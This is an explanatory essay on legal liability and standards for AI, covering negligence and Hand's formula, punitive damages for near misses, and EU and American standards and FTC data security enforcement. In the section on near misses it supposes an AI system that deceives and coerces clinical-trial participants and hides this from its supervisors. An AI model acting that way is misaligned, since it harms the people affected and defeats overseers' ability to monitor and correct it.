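Jurors rarely see the formula. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation, and mentions neither probabilities nor costs. Lawyers and experts can still present the arithmetic, and judges use it to explain their decisions. But a developer should be careful about relying on it, because in experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed lives against costs beforehand. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns more about judges, who lack technical expertise and so may shape AI development in ways they don't intend.

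### Losses larger than the company

Once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm might be, as Weil pointed out in an essay for Noema.

Insurance raises the amount a company can pay, but not by enough. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover entirely or mostly.

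Ramakrishnan illustrates the effect with three safety programmes and a developer that has $5 billion in assets. The developer cannot lose more than that, so it has reason to plan as if the catastrophe would cost $5 billion. Under strict liability, it would buy only the basic programme, although all three steps are worth taking.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes reasonable care escapes liability and keeps its assets. His own figures support this only in part. With the basic programme, the developer spends $10 million and has a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for an expected cost of $60 million. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, buying it for $50 million is cheaper. But under Hand's formula, reasonable care means the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, and a developer that cared only about money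 would do better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan's other argument may matter more in practice. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing might save the company. They cannot say this under strict liability, because good testing is no defence.

The nuclear industry has had a different arrangement since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes how American law caps an operator's liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. The cap helps victims get money quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for critical AI accidents, in which the developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a fixed amount. The paper argues that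 a cap changes little, since a company's solvency already limits what it can pay.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a power plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute describes such harm as too large for any victim or insurer to absorb, but when harm is that large, the threat of damages has the least effect on a company that could not pay them.

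### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is for courts to add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster. These damages would cover the risk of that disaster, and the developer could still pay them because the disaster has not occurred.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

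In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one claimant's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the claimant's injury is connected to the catastrophe. EP measures how much precautions against this injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries. Developers would therefore pay most for the kinds of failure whose prevention would also help prevent a disaster.

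The clinical trial example works only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If it had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer could expect to pay 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a $2 billion risk. Weil's formula avoids this shortfall if CT is the expected harm, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. Punitive damages would then rise tenfold to $20 billion, which the developer might not be able to pay either. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would return the damages to $2 billion and the expected payment to $200 million.

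Existing law is also an obstacle. Weil accepts that claimants in most AI cases would struggle to prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be constitutional, and the multiple in his example is 200. He thinks state courts could relax the malice requirement, or legislatures could abolish it. A statute would still have to satisfy the constitutional limit, although courts might defer more to a legislature than to a jury.

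*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that smaller harms connected to catastrophic ones may be hard to find, and doubts that such an indirect and noisy signal would make developers more careful. It proposes that the government insure the largest risks, with developers contributing in advance according to the risk they create. Weil concedes part of the objection. His proposal will not deter developers enough if they expect no near misses before a disaster, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do nothing about large ones.

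Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, about which experts disagree enormously. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, when they know less. He told AXRP that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. This argument is weaker when awards approach the limits of what a company can pay. The errors then do not cancel out, because an award that is far too low saves the developer money, while one that is far too high may only bankrupt it.

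Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, to reach companies that ignore the threat of damages. A developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough money to cover the risk would not be allowed to release the model. This is probably the most practical part of his plan, because the developer would start paying for the risk at release rather than after an accident. But insurers would need the same uncertain estimates to set their prices.

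In the practice case, suppose a jury found that releasing the agent also carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which adds $100 million of expected loss. The evaluation already removes $7.5 million of expected loss, so it would pay for itself if it also cut the catastrophic risk by more than an eighth. Under current law the stranger would probably not get punitive damages, because skipping a test that seemed to cost more than it was worth is weak evidence of recklessness. But the stranger could argue that the $100 million belongs in Hand's formula anyway, because P × L covers foreseeable losses whether or not they happen. The developer would answer that a defendant is liable only for the kind of harm that made its conduct careless, and that a few ruined servers are a different kind of harm from a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

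## What legal force a written standard has

When nobody can estimate the risk reliably, a court or regulator may prefer to rely on a document in which engineers have written down what a careful company does. For AI, such documents include ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company should manage its AI work, and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the American standards agency NIST. In an American injury case, following such a document is one more piece of evidence in a company's favour. Following an officially recognised standard has a stronger effect in European product safety law, where regulators must presume that the company has met the legal requirements the standard covers.

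### Standards as evidence in American courts

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined 107 American cases, many of them about ladders, vehicles and industrial machines. They searched a legal database for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and kept the cases in which a court had seriously discussed how a standard affected its decision. They conclude that following a standard almost never settles a case, and that breaking one is seldom enough on its own to make a company liable.

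Most often, a party offers a standard to show what reasonable care required or how safe a product should have been. A party may also use one to prove that a safer design was feasible, that the industry knew of a danger by a certain date, that an advertisement was false, or that the company does not deserve punitive damages. A standard can be good evidence on one of these points and poor evidence on another. Suppose an AI agent causes an accident in 2027 and a standards body publishes a standard test for such agents in 2028. The standard may help show that developers could have run the test in 2027, but it does not prove that they already knew of the danger.

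Courts also consider whom a standard addresses. American workplace safety rules bind employers, so some judges have refused to let claimants use them against the manufacturer of a machine. Similar disputes are likely in AI, where one company may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a third may use that product.

Hurwitz and Lu gave the case summaries and outlines for their survey to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and drafted two parts of the article. They revised the text, but some errors remain. One footnote merges two unrelated cases, and another attributes to *The T.J. Hooper* a quotation that does not appear in it. Hurwitz and Lu also say that their sample is not comprehensive, and "almost never" is their impression of the cases rather than a calculated percentage. Their main conclusion is still safe because it agrees with settled law, including Hand's rule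 that an industry cannot set its own legal standard. But it is risky to rely on the survey's account of a particular case without reading the opinion.

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones, at least at first. Standards for cars and electrical equipment recorded what engineers had learned from decades of accidents. Committees are writing AI standards before engineers have much comparable experience with AI, so a court has less reason to assume that a standard reflects such experience.

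### When breaking a written rule is enough

A written rule has much more force if a legislature or agency has made it law. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a safety law is negligent for that reason alone, and the jury does not have to decide what a reasonable person would have done. The doctrine applies only if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred.

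The usual example is *Martin v. Herzog*, which New York's highest court decided in 1920. A car hit a buggy travelling at night without the lights a statute required, and the buggy's driver was killed. The trial judge had let the jury decide how much the missing lights mattered. Judge Cardozo held that the unexcused failure to carry them was "negligence in itself", but that it counted only if it had contributed to the accident.

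The same court later recognised limits. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor treated a patient without the licence the law required, and she became paralysed. The court held that the missing licence did not prove careless treatment. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit two people walking on the wrong side of a highway. The court excused them because the traffic on the correct side was much heavier, and obeying the statute would have put them in more danger.

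A voluntary standard has this effect only if a law or regulation adopts it. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that presidential orders on AI would qualify, because the orders mostly instruct agencies and often state that they create no private rights.

Breaking a safety law hurts a company's legal position more than obeying it helps. Under Section 4 of the 1998 restatement of product liability law, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury should consider that but may still find it defective. This makes sense if lawmakers set only a minimum and could not consider every danger. Section 4 covers statutes and regulations, not voluntary standards, although Hurwitz and Lu cite it when discussing both.

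Occasionally a federal standard blocks state injury claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the federal regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a state jury could not take that choice away. A claim is blocked only when it conflicts with a federal rule set by Congress or a regulator, so a voluntary AI framework would not block one.

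### The scaffold with covered labels

Courts disagree more about standards in strict liability, where the manufacturer's care is supposed to be irrelevant. In Pennsylvania, Michael Sullivan was seriously injured when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed. Two pins held the platform in place, and he argued that a user could accidentally turn them out of position during normal work. The manufacturer, Werner, wanted to tell the jury that the scaffold met federal workplace safety (OSHA) rules and the voluntary standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

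The trial judge excluded this evidence. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers first had to cover its OSHA and ANSI labels with exhibit stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Mundy (2023), writing for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, upheld the exclusion of evidence that the product complied with a standard. Mundy reasoned that compliance shows only that the manufacturer took care, or that some organisation would approve of the product, and that neither is a characteristic of the product itself. A manufacturer can presumably still describe the features that make its scaffold comply, without mentioning the standard.

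Todd (2023), dissenting in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, replied that standards help a jury judge whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. According to an industry group's brief that Todd cites, 44 states admit evidence that a product met government safety standards, and 46 admit evidence that it met voluntary ones. Only Montana shares Pennsylvania's exclusion. Todd also thought it unfair that Pennsylvania lets claimants tell the jury that a product broke a standard.

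Donohue (2023) cast the deciding vote, concurring in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*. Donohue agreed with much of Mundy's reasoning but upheld the exclusion on a narrower ground, because Werner had never given the trial judge the standards or explained how they related to anything the jury had to decide. To show why this mattered, Donohue drew on the findings in a dispute between two ladder companies to describe how ANSI's ladder standards are made. A trade association of ladder makers and suppliers paid for the standards. Manufacturers could hold no more than a third of the committee's seats, with users and other interests holding the rest, and each manufacturer tested its own ladders for compliance. The judge in that dispute found that the committee had not meant one clause to outlaw a type of ladder that its members already sold. Donohue suggested that a standard that merely approves existing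 designs may be no more than evidence of industry custom.

Hurwitz and Lu present the exclusion of evidence that a product met industry and government standards as the court's holding, but Justice Mundy wrote for only three of the six justices. Pennsylvania's trial judges still exclude such evidence, because a 1987 precedent requires it and no majority has overruled that precedent. In *McDonnell v. MTD Products, Inc* (Bowes, 2026), a man slipped while mowing a steep slope and the mower's blade mangled his foot. The trial judge granted his request to exclude evidence that the mower met these standards. The jury found for the manufacturer anyway, and the appeal court affirmed.

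Todd seems right that jurors can hear about a standard without treating it as the law, but Donohue's questions would be more useful in an AI case. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but hardly evidence that a particular agent asks for permission before deleting files. Jurors would learn much more about the product from a standard that tests exactly that behaviour.

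### Ohio's exception

A legislature can decide that following a written standard *is* enough. Ohio did this for cybersecurity in its Data Protection Act of 2018. If a business suffers a data breach and is sued for careless security, it can defeat the claim by proving that it had and followed a written cybersecurity programme. The programme must "reasonably conform" to one of the frameworks named in the statute, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 series. If the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to adapt.

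The defence covers tort claims but not claims for breach of contract, and the business has to prove that it qualifies. The programme must also suit the size and resources of the business and the sensitivity of its data. A court therefore still has to decide what is reasonable, although it starts from a list of security measures. A business without such a programme faces no penalty under the statute and is subject to the ordinary law of negligence. Utah and Iowa have passed similar laws, while Connecticut's protects only against punitive damages.

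Other statutes give standards a weaker effect. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the federal safety standards for the risk, but the claimant can argue that those standards were inadequate. Michigan once went further and shielded the makers of most federally approved drugs almost completely from liability. Hurwitz and Lu describe that law as if it were still in force, but Michigan repealed it in 2023.

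Several American AI statutes and bills contain provisions like Ohio's. Supporters argue that a definite reward persuades companies to adopt a safety programme they might otherwise put off. This argument is stronger for cybersecurity, where thousands of organisations had used the named frameworks for years and attackers had constantly tested them. An AI safe harbour could protect a company for following a framework that nobody has yet shown to prevent harm.

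### How a European standard gets its legal force

In European product safety law, protection of this kind is the normal arrangement. The EU limits its legislation to general safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. A standard gets its legal force in stages:

1. The legislature writes an *essential requirement*, which sets out a result without the technical means of achieving it. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy".
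2. The European Commission sends a *standardisation request* to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are the national standards bodies. They may decline.
3. A technical committee drafts the standard. The national bodies collect comments from the public and vote on the draft.
4. The Commission, with help from outside consultants, assesses whether the standard satisfies its request.
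5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.
6. A company that follows the cited standard then benefits from a *presumption of conformity*.
7. A member state or the European Parliament can make a *formal objection* if it believes that the standard falls short of the legal requirement. The Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider can show it has met the AI Act's requirements without following a standard, and that it remains fully responsible for meeting them even if it does follow one. But a provider that chooses its own method has to persuade the regulator that the method is good enough. For some systems, following the standard also avoids an outside inspection.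 The provider of a high-risk biometric system can assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or an official substitute for them.

A standard that has not been cited in the EU's Official Journal gives no presumption of conformity, however well respected it is. A developer can show a European regulator its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but only as evidence, much as it would in an American court.

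### Private rules that are part of EU law

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to decide what kind of rules these committees write. A builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which can make it swell, and the floors and walls cracked. The builder repaired the damage and sued Irish Asphalt for selling stone of poor quality. A harmonised standard covered this type of stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what effect the standard had.

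The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, because the Commission requests the standard, supervises the work and gives the result legal effect by citing it. EU judges can therefore interpret such standards. But the court also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind an Irish judge who had to decide whether the stone in a sales dispute was good enough under the law on sales. The presumption exists to let products circulate within the EU, not to settle private disputes about quality.

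The second case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P), was about free access to these standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the copyright of the standards bodies, which finance themselves partly by selling copies. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that the standards are part of EU law, and that the public interest in being able to find out what they require outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interest. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

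For AI, the two judgments mean that a person harmed by a high-risk system should be able to obtain the cited standard and check whether the provider followed it. They also make the Commission responsible for what the committees write. After the 2016 judgment, the Commission checked standards more strictly before citing them, and industry groups complained of a backlog. The court's reasoning depends on the Commission controlling the process, and that control is harder to exercise when most of the expertise is in the companies it regulates.

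### The AI Act's late standards

The committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 drafts the AI Act's standards. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but the committee missed the April 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was prEN 18286 on quality management. Another draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that clarified what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) expected the first results no earlier than the middle of the year, only weeks before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

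The delay had several causes. The Commission made its request a year before the legislature adopted the Act, so the committee began work while the text could still change. The committee also could not just copy existing international standards, because ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with how an organisation manages itself, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the Act covers such different uses of AI that it is hard to write one standard for all of them.

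The EU responded by postponing the rules. Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month. Mills (2026) gives the new dates in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. The postponement does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which already apply.

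Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments hardly change that. This criticism of the duties is fair, since "appropriate" accuracy will be as vague in 2027 as it was in 2026 unless somebody explains it. But the standards committee also needed more time. If it uses the extra months well, companies will at least know one accepted way to comply before regulators can punish them.

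If the committee does not finish, the Commission can write the rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt *common specifications* if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, and it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. It can also do so if the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. Following a common specification gives a company the same presumption of conformity, but a company that uses its own solution must justify it as at least equivalent, so common specifications are less voluntary than standards. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

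This fallback answers the objection that private bodies can delay a law by working slowly. However, the Commission would need the same technical knowledge as the committee and would have less time. It might also consult many of the same experts.

### Who writes the standards

National standards bodies choose most of the experts on JTC 21. Taking part takes years, and somebody else usually has to pay for the expert's time, which large companies can afford more easily than charities or universities. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of the committee in early 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. EU law requires standards bodies to involve consumers, trade unions and small businesses. The European organisations that represent these groups can comment on drafts and attend meetings, but the national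 bodies do the voting.

Companies have to be involved because they know how their systems work and which tests are practical. But like the German industry associations that propose their own security standards, they may write their existing practices into the standard. Donohue's account of the ladder committee suggests that dividing seats fairly does not prevent this. An AI committee with a larger share of company members has at least as much reason to protect existing products. The Commission's assessment should catch the worst cases if its consultants are independent and have enough time.

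### Whether process standards avoid the hard choices

Many AI standards describe how a company should identify risks, choose suitable tests, and record and review the results, but do not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the AI Act's standard on accuracy to be of this kind, because European standards bodies usually avoid value judgments and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates.

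Their example is an app that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and advertises 99.8% accuracy. If 100,000 people use the app and 200 of them have melanoma, a program that tells everybody they are healthy is right 99,800 times, or 99.8%, and misses every cancer. Somebody has to choose a better measure, which means deciding how many healthy people the app may wrongly flag to find one more cancer. The provider must also decide whose skin to test it on and what score is good enough for release. These are partly moral decisions, and a standard that only requires the provider to "select and justify appropriate metrics" leaves all of them to the provider.

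Even a fixed score would leave some choices open. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that developers can often build many models with similar overall accuracy that make mistakes about different people. One model might reject a job applicant whom an equally accurate model would invite to an interview. They suggest that providers train several comparable models, find the people about whom the models disagree, and tell the organisations that use the system how unreliable its answers are in those cases. A standards committee could require this without deciding how many mistakes are acceptable.

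Process standards can still be useful. If a provider has to write down why it accepted a certain number of missed cancers, a regulator can examine that decision and perhaps reject it. Hurwitz and Lu expect the parties in an American lawsuit to argue about whether the company had a defensible safety process at all, and a process standard gives expert witnesses something to compare it with. Even if the company followed the standard, the claimant can argue that its process never considered the danger that caused the harm. But complete paperwork does not prove that a system is safe. The presumption of conformity makes a regulator more likely to treat it as proof, especially where the standard has no test that a bad system would fail.

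### A standard for the practice case

The practice case mentions no written standard. If one had existed before the release and had called for developers of coding agents to commission an outside evaluation, its effect on the developer would depend on which law applied.

| Law | If the developer had followed the standard | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence, voluntary standard | Evidence of care, which the jury may reject | Evidence of carelessness, which the jury may reject |
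| American negligence, after a regulation adopts the standard | Evidence of care, usually not a complete defence | Often proves breach, if the regulation aims to protect outsiders' property |
| Strict product liability in Pennsylvania | The jury would not hear about it | The jury might hear about it |
| A law like Ohio's | A full defence, but only against claims over data breaches | No penalty |
| EU product safety law, after citation in the Official Journal | The regulator would presume conformity | The developer would have to show conformity in another way |

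The developer skipped the evaluation, so the right-hand column applies. A voluntary standard would probably help the stranger most on the issue of the $20 million cost. The developer could still argue that the evaluation cost more than the risk it removed, but it would have to explain why a committee of experts recommended the evaluation anyway. The stranger should find out whether the committee considered the cost.

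If the developer had followed a different standard that accepts in-house testing, it could tell the jury so in most American courts. The stranger could then ask who wrote that standard. If engineers from the developer and the two rivals that also skip outside evaluation dominated the committee, the standard would add little to the developer's existing evidence of custom.

In the EU, the standards JTC 21 is drafting would probably not cover this agent, because writing software is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. The provider of the underlying model may have separate duties, which it can meet through the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. Even compliance with a cited standard would not necessarily defeat the stranger's claim. The Irish judge was free to find the stone defective despite the presumption, and a national court could reason the same way about an agent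 that passed every test in the standard and then damaged someone's servers.

A written standard is unlikely to have included the newer test, which was only six months old. JTC 21 had not finished its first standards two years after the Commission requested them. A claimant who relies on a very recent method will therefore usually have to prove its value with research papers and expert witnesses.

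## How regulators turn a general duty into specific demands

When no committee has finished a suitable standard, a regulator can work out for itself what a general duty requires. European environmental authorities do this by negotiating a reference document with industry and writing its figures into each factory's permit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings individual cases against companies with careless data security. European data protection law imposes a broad duty and leaves authorities and courts to apply it, usually after something has gone wrong. All three methods are slow, but at different stages, and each gives companies a different opportunity to influence the result.

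### Best available techniques

Some 75,000 factories and large farms in the EU need permits based on "best available techniques", by the count of EU-BRITE, the European Commission bureau in Seville that coordinates the work. The Industrial Emissions Directive, in its amended form (European Union, *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), defines each word:

- *Techniques* include the technology and also how the operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and closes the plant.
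- *Available* techniques are developed enough for the industry to adopt them on economically and technically viable terms, considering their costs and advantages. A technique from outside the EU counts if the operator can reasonably get it.
- *Best* means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate.

The directive has another name, "emerging technique", for a promising method that nobody has yet developed commercially.

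Experts prepare a separate document for each industry. National governments, companies, environmental groups and the EU's chemicals agency send members to a working group, which identifies the pollutants that matter and collects figures from operating plants. The bureau compares the plants' emissions with the techniques they use and circulates drafts. At a final meeting the experts try to agree on conclusions, and members who disagree can have a reasoned objection recorded. A wider forum then gives a public opinion, a committee of member states votes, and the Commission adopts the conclusions as a legal decision. The final meeting to replace the 2007 ceramics document, held in February 2026, lasted five days and drew more than 130 experts, according to EU-BRITE's *BREF News* (2026).

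The conclusions usually state a range of emissions and let the operator choose how to achieve it. For example, the 2017 conclusions on large combustion plants give a range for nitrogen oxides from large existing power stations that burn pulverised hard coal. The range is 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas, averaged over a year.

The authority that issues the permit must keep normal emissions within that range. Under the original directive it could set the limit at 150, and authorities mostly chose the lenient end. Since the 2024 amendment, the directive has required them to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve, and the operator must analyse whether the plant could reach 65. An authority may go above 150 only if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of staying within the range disproportionate to the environmental benefit. It must give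 its reasons in the permit and reconsider the exception at least every four years.

Authorities have four years after the conclusions appear to update existing permits and ensure that plants comply. New plants get no such delay, as EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has introduced updated BATs for steel and steel enterprises* reports for conclusions covering roughly 1,000 metal plants. In the combustion case, the experts first met in 2011, the Commission published the conclusions in August 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply, almost ten years after the process began. Seven months before that deadline, an EU court annulled the decision because the Commission had used the wrong voting rule, but the court kept the limits in force while the Commission adopted them again.

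The amended directive is meant to speed this up. It limits each exchange of information to four years and sets a goal of reviewing every document every eight years. It also required the Commission to revise the rules for these exchanges by 1 July 2026, but the member states' committee did not approve the draft until 13 July, according to EU-BRITE's *BREF News*.

Industry influence is the other weakness. Greenpeace reported in 2015 that 183 of the 352 members of the combustion working group worked for the regulated companies or their lobby groups. Excluding them would be hard because they run the plants and hold the data. Even an honest working group mostly describes what good plants already achieve. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, wants future conclusions to push industry towards zero pollution and climate neutrality (EEB, 2024), but a survey of existing plants is poorly suited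 to doing that.

### The FTC and "reasonable" data security

The FTC has no general rulebook on data security. It relies on Section 5 of a 1914 statute, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An FTC complaint typically lists a company's security failures and alleges that together they were unreasonable. Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, which binds them for years without an admission of fault.

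The hotel company Wyndham fought the FTC's case against it. Hackers had broken into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. The first time, they guessed their way into an administrator's account and took data from more than 500,000 accounts. The second time, they reused malicious software that Wyndham had failed to look for after the first attack, and Wyndham did not notice the breach for two months. According to the FTC, the hackers took card details from over 619,000 customers in total, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer.

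In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected Wyndham's argument that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The court held that a business regulated by a civil statute is entitled to only a modest degree of notice, and has enough if it can reasonably foresee that a court *could* find its conduct unlawful. The judges read the statute as calling for a cost-benefit analysis much like Hand's formula, with the burden measured by what stronger security would cost consumers. They accepted that some cases would be close but did not consider this one of them. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points, and after the second attack the company could hardly be surprised that a court might find its security inadequate.

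The court also considered what Wyndham could have read beforehand. The FTC had published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the alleged practices, and its 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, listed very similar failures. The judges thought such complaints helped companies see the risk of liability. They found consent orders of little use, because an order governs what one company must do in future and does not establish what the law required of it in the past. They conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to study FTC complaints. When they asked how anyone would have known to do so, the FTC's lawyer answered that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the FTC is doing.

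The appeals court decided only that the case could go ahead. Wyndham settled a few months later. As Bender explains in *Wyndham Settles Federal Trade Commission Charges*, the company agreed to a twenty-year order with annual security audits and a programme "designed to reasonably protect cardholder data".

### An order to be reasonable

The case of LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer, showed what was wrong with that kind of wording. Around 2005, someone violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on the billing manager's computer. The manager's documents folder was shared through the program, and for almost a year it held a 1,718-page file with personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security firm, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across the network. After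 LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, although the company had stopped operating by then. The FTC could have ordered LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs, but it challenged the company's data security as a whole.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit assumed that careless security could be an unfair practice but threw out the FTC's order because no court could enforce it. In the court's example, the FTC complains that LabMD left out a security measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Because the order does not mention x, the judge cannot choose between them, and the FTC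 cannot prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was helping to run the company. LabMD could face a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one.

The word "reasonable" has meaning, since judges and juries choose between experts on reasonable care in every negligence trial. But a negligence verdict compensates someone for past harm, whereas an order is meant to let the regulator punish future departures from it. On this reading, the two appeal decisions are compatible. A statute can leave "reasonable" open until a regulator applies it to a company, but by the time the regulator issues an order, it should be able to say what the company must do. Montana's Attorney General had similar difficulty saying what speed was required of a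 motorist.

*New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020) describes seven orders from the previous year that the FTC had made more specific. They still required a general security programme but added particular safeguards. Bricker Graydon's *FTC announces new and improved data security guidance* lists these as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring systems and encryption. Outside assessors had to keep their working papers and show them to the FTC, which could reject an assessor every two years. Senior officers had to certify compliance every year, and the board had to see the written programme.

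A recent example is the FTC's case against Illuminate Education, a school software company whose data breach exposed the records of 10 million students. The FTC alleged that Illuminate had stored student data in readable text until January 2022 and had left inactive accounts open, although a contractor had warned it about numerous weaknesses as early as 2020. The proposed ten-year order, described in Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*, required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), periodic reviews of who has access, and an inventory of the data. After taking public comments, the FTC tightened the rules on keeping less data, as the privacy group EPIC had asked, and made the order final in June 2026, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). Most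 of these terms are specific enough that a judge could check them without expert testimony on what "reasonable" means.

Few companies receive such an order. DFRLab's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024) found 47 cybersecurity cases between 2002 and 2024 that relied on Section 5 alone, or about two a year. Other companies have to infer their duties from those complaints, and many apparently don't, since the FTC criticised companies for storing personal data unencrypted in 20 of the complaints between 2005 and 2024.

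The FTC also generally cannot seek civil penalties for a first breach of Section 5, though it can seek them from a company that breaks an order or a specific rule. A company that ignores the FTC's earlier cases therefore mainly risks being ordered to comply.

### Data protection law and "appropriate" security

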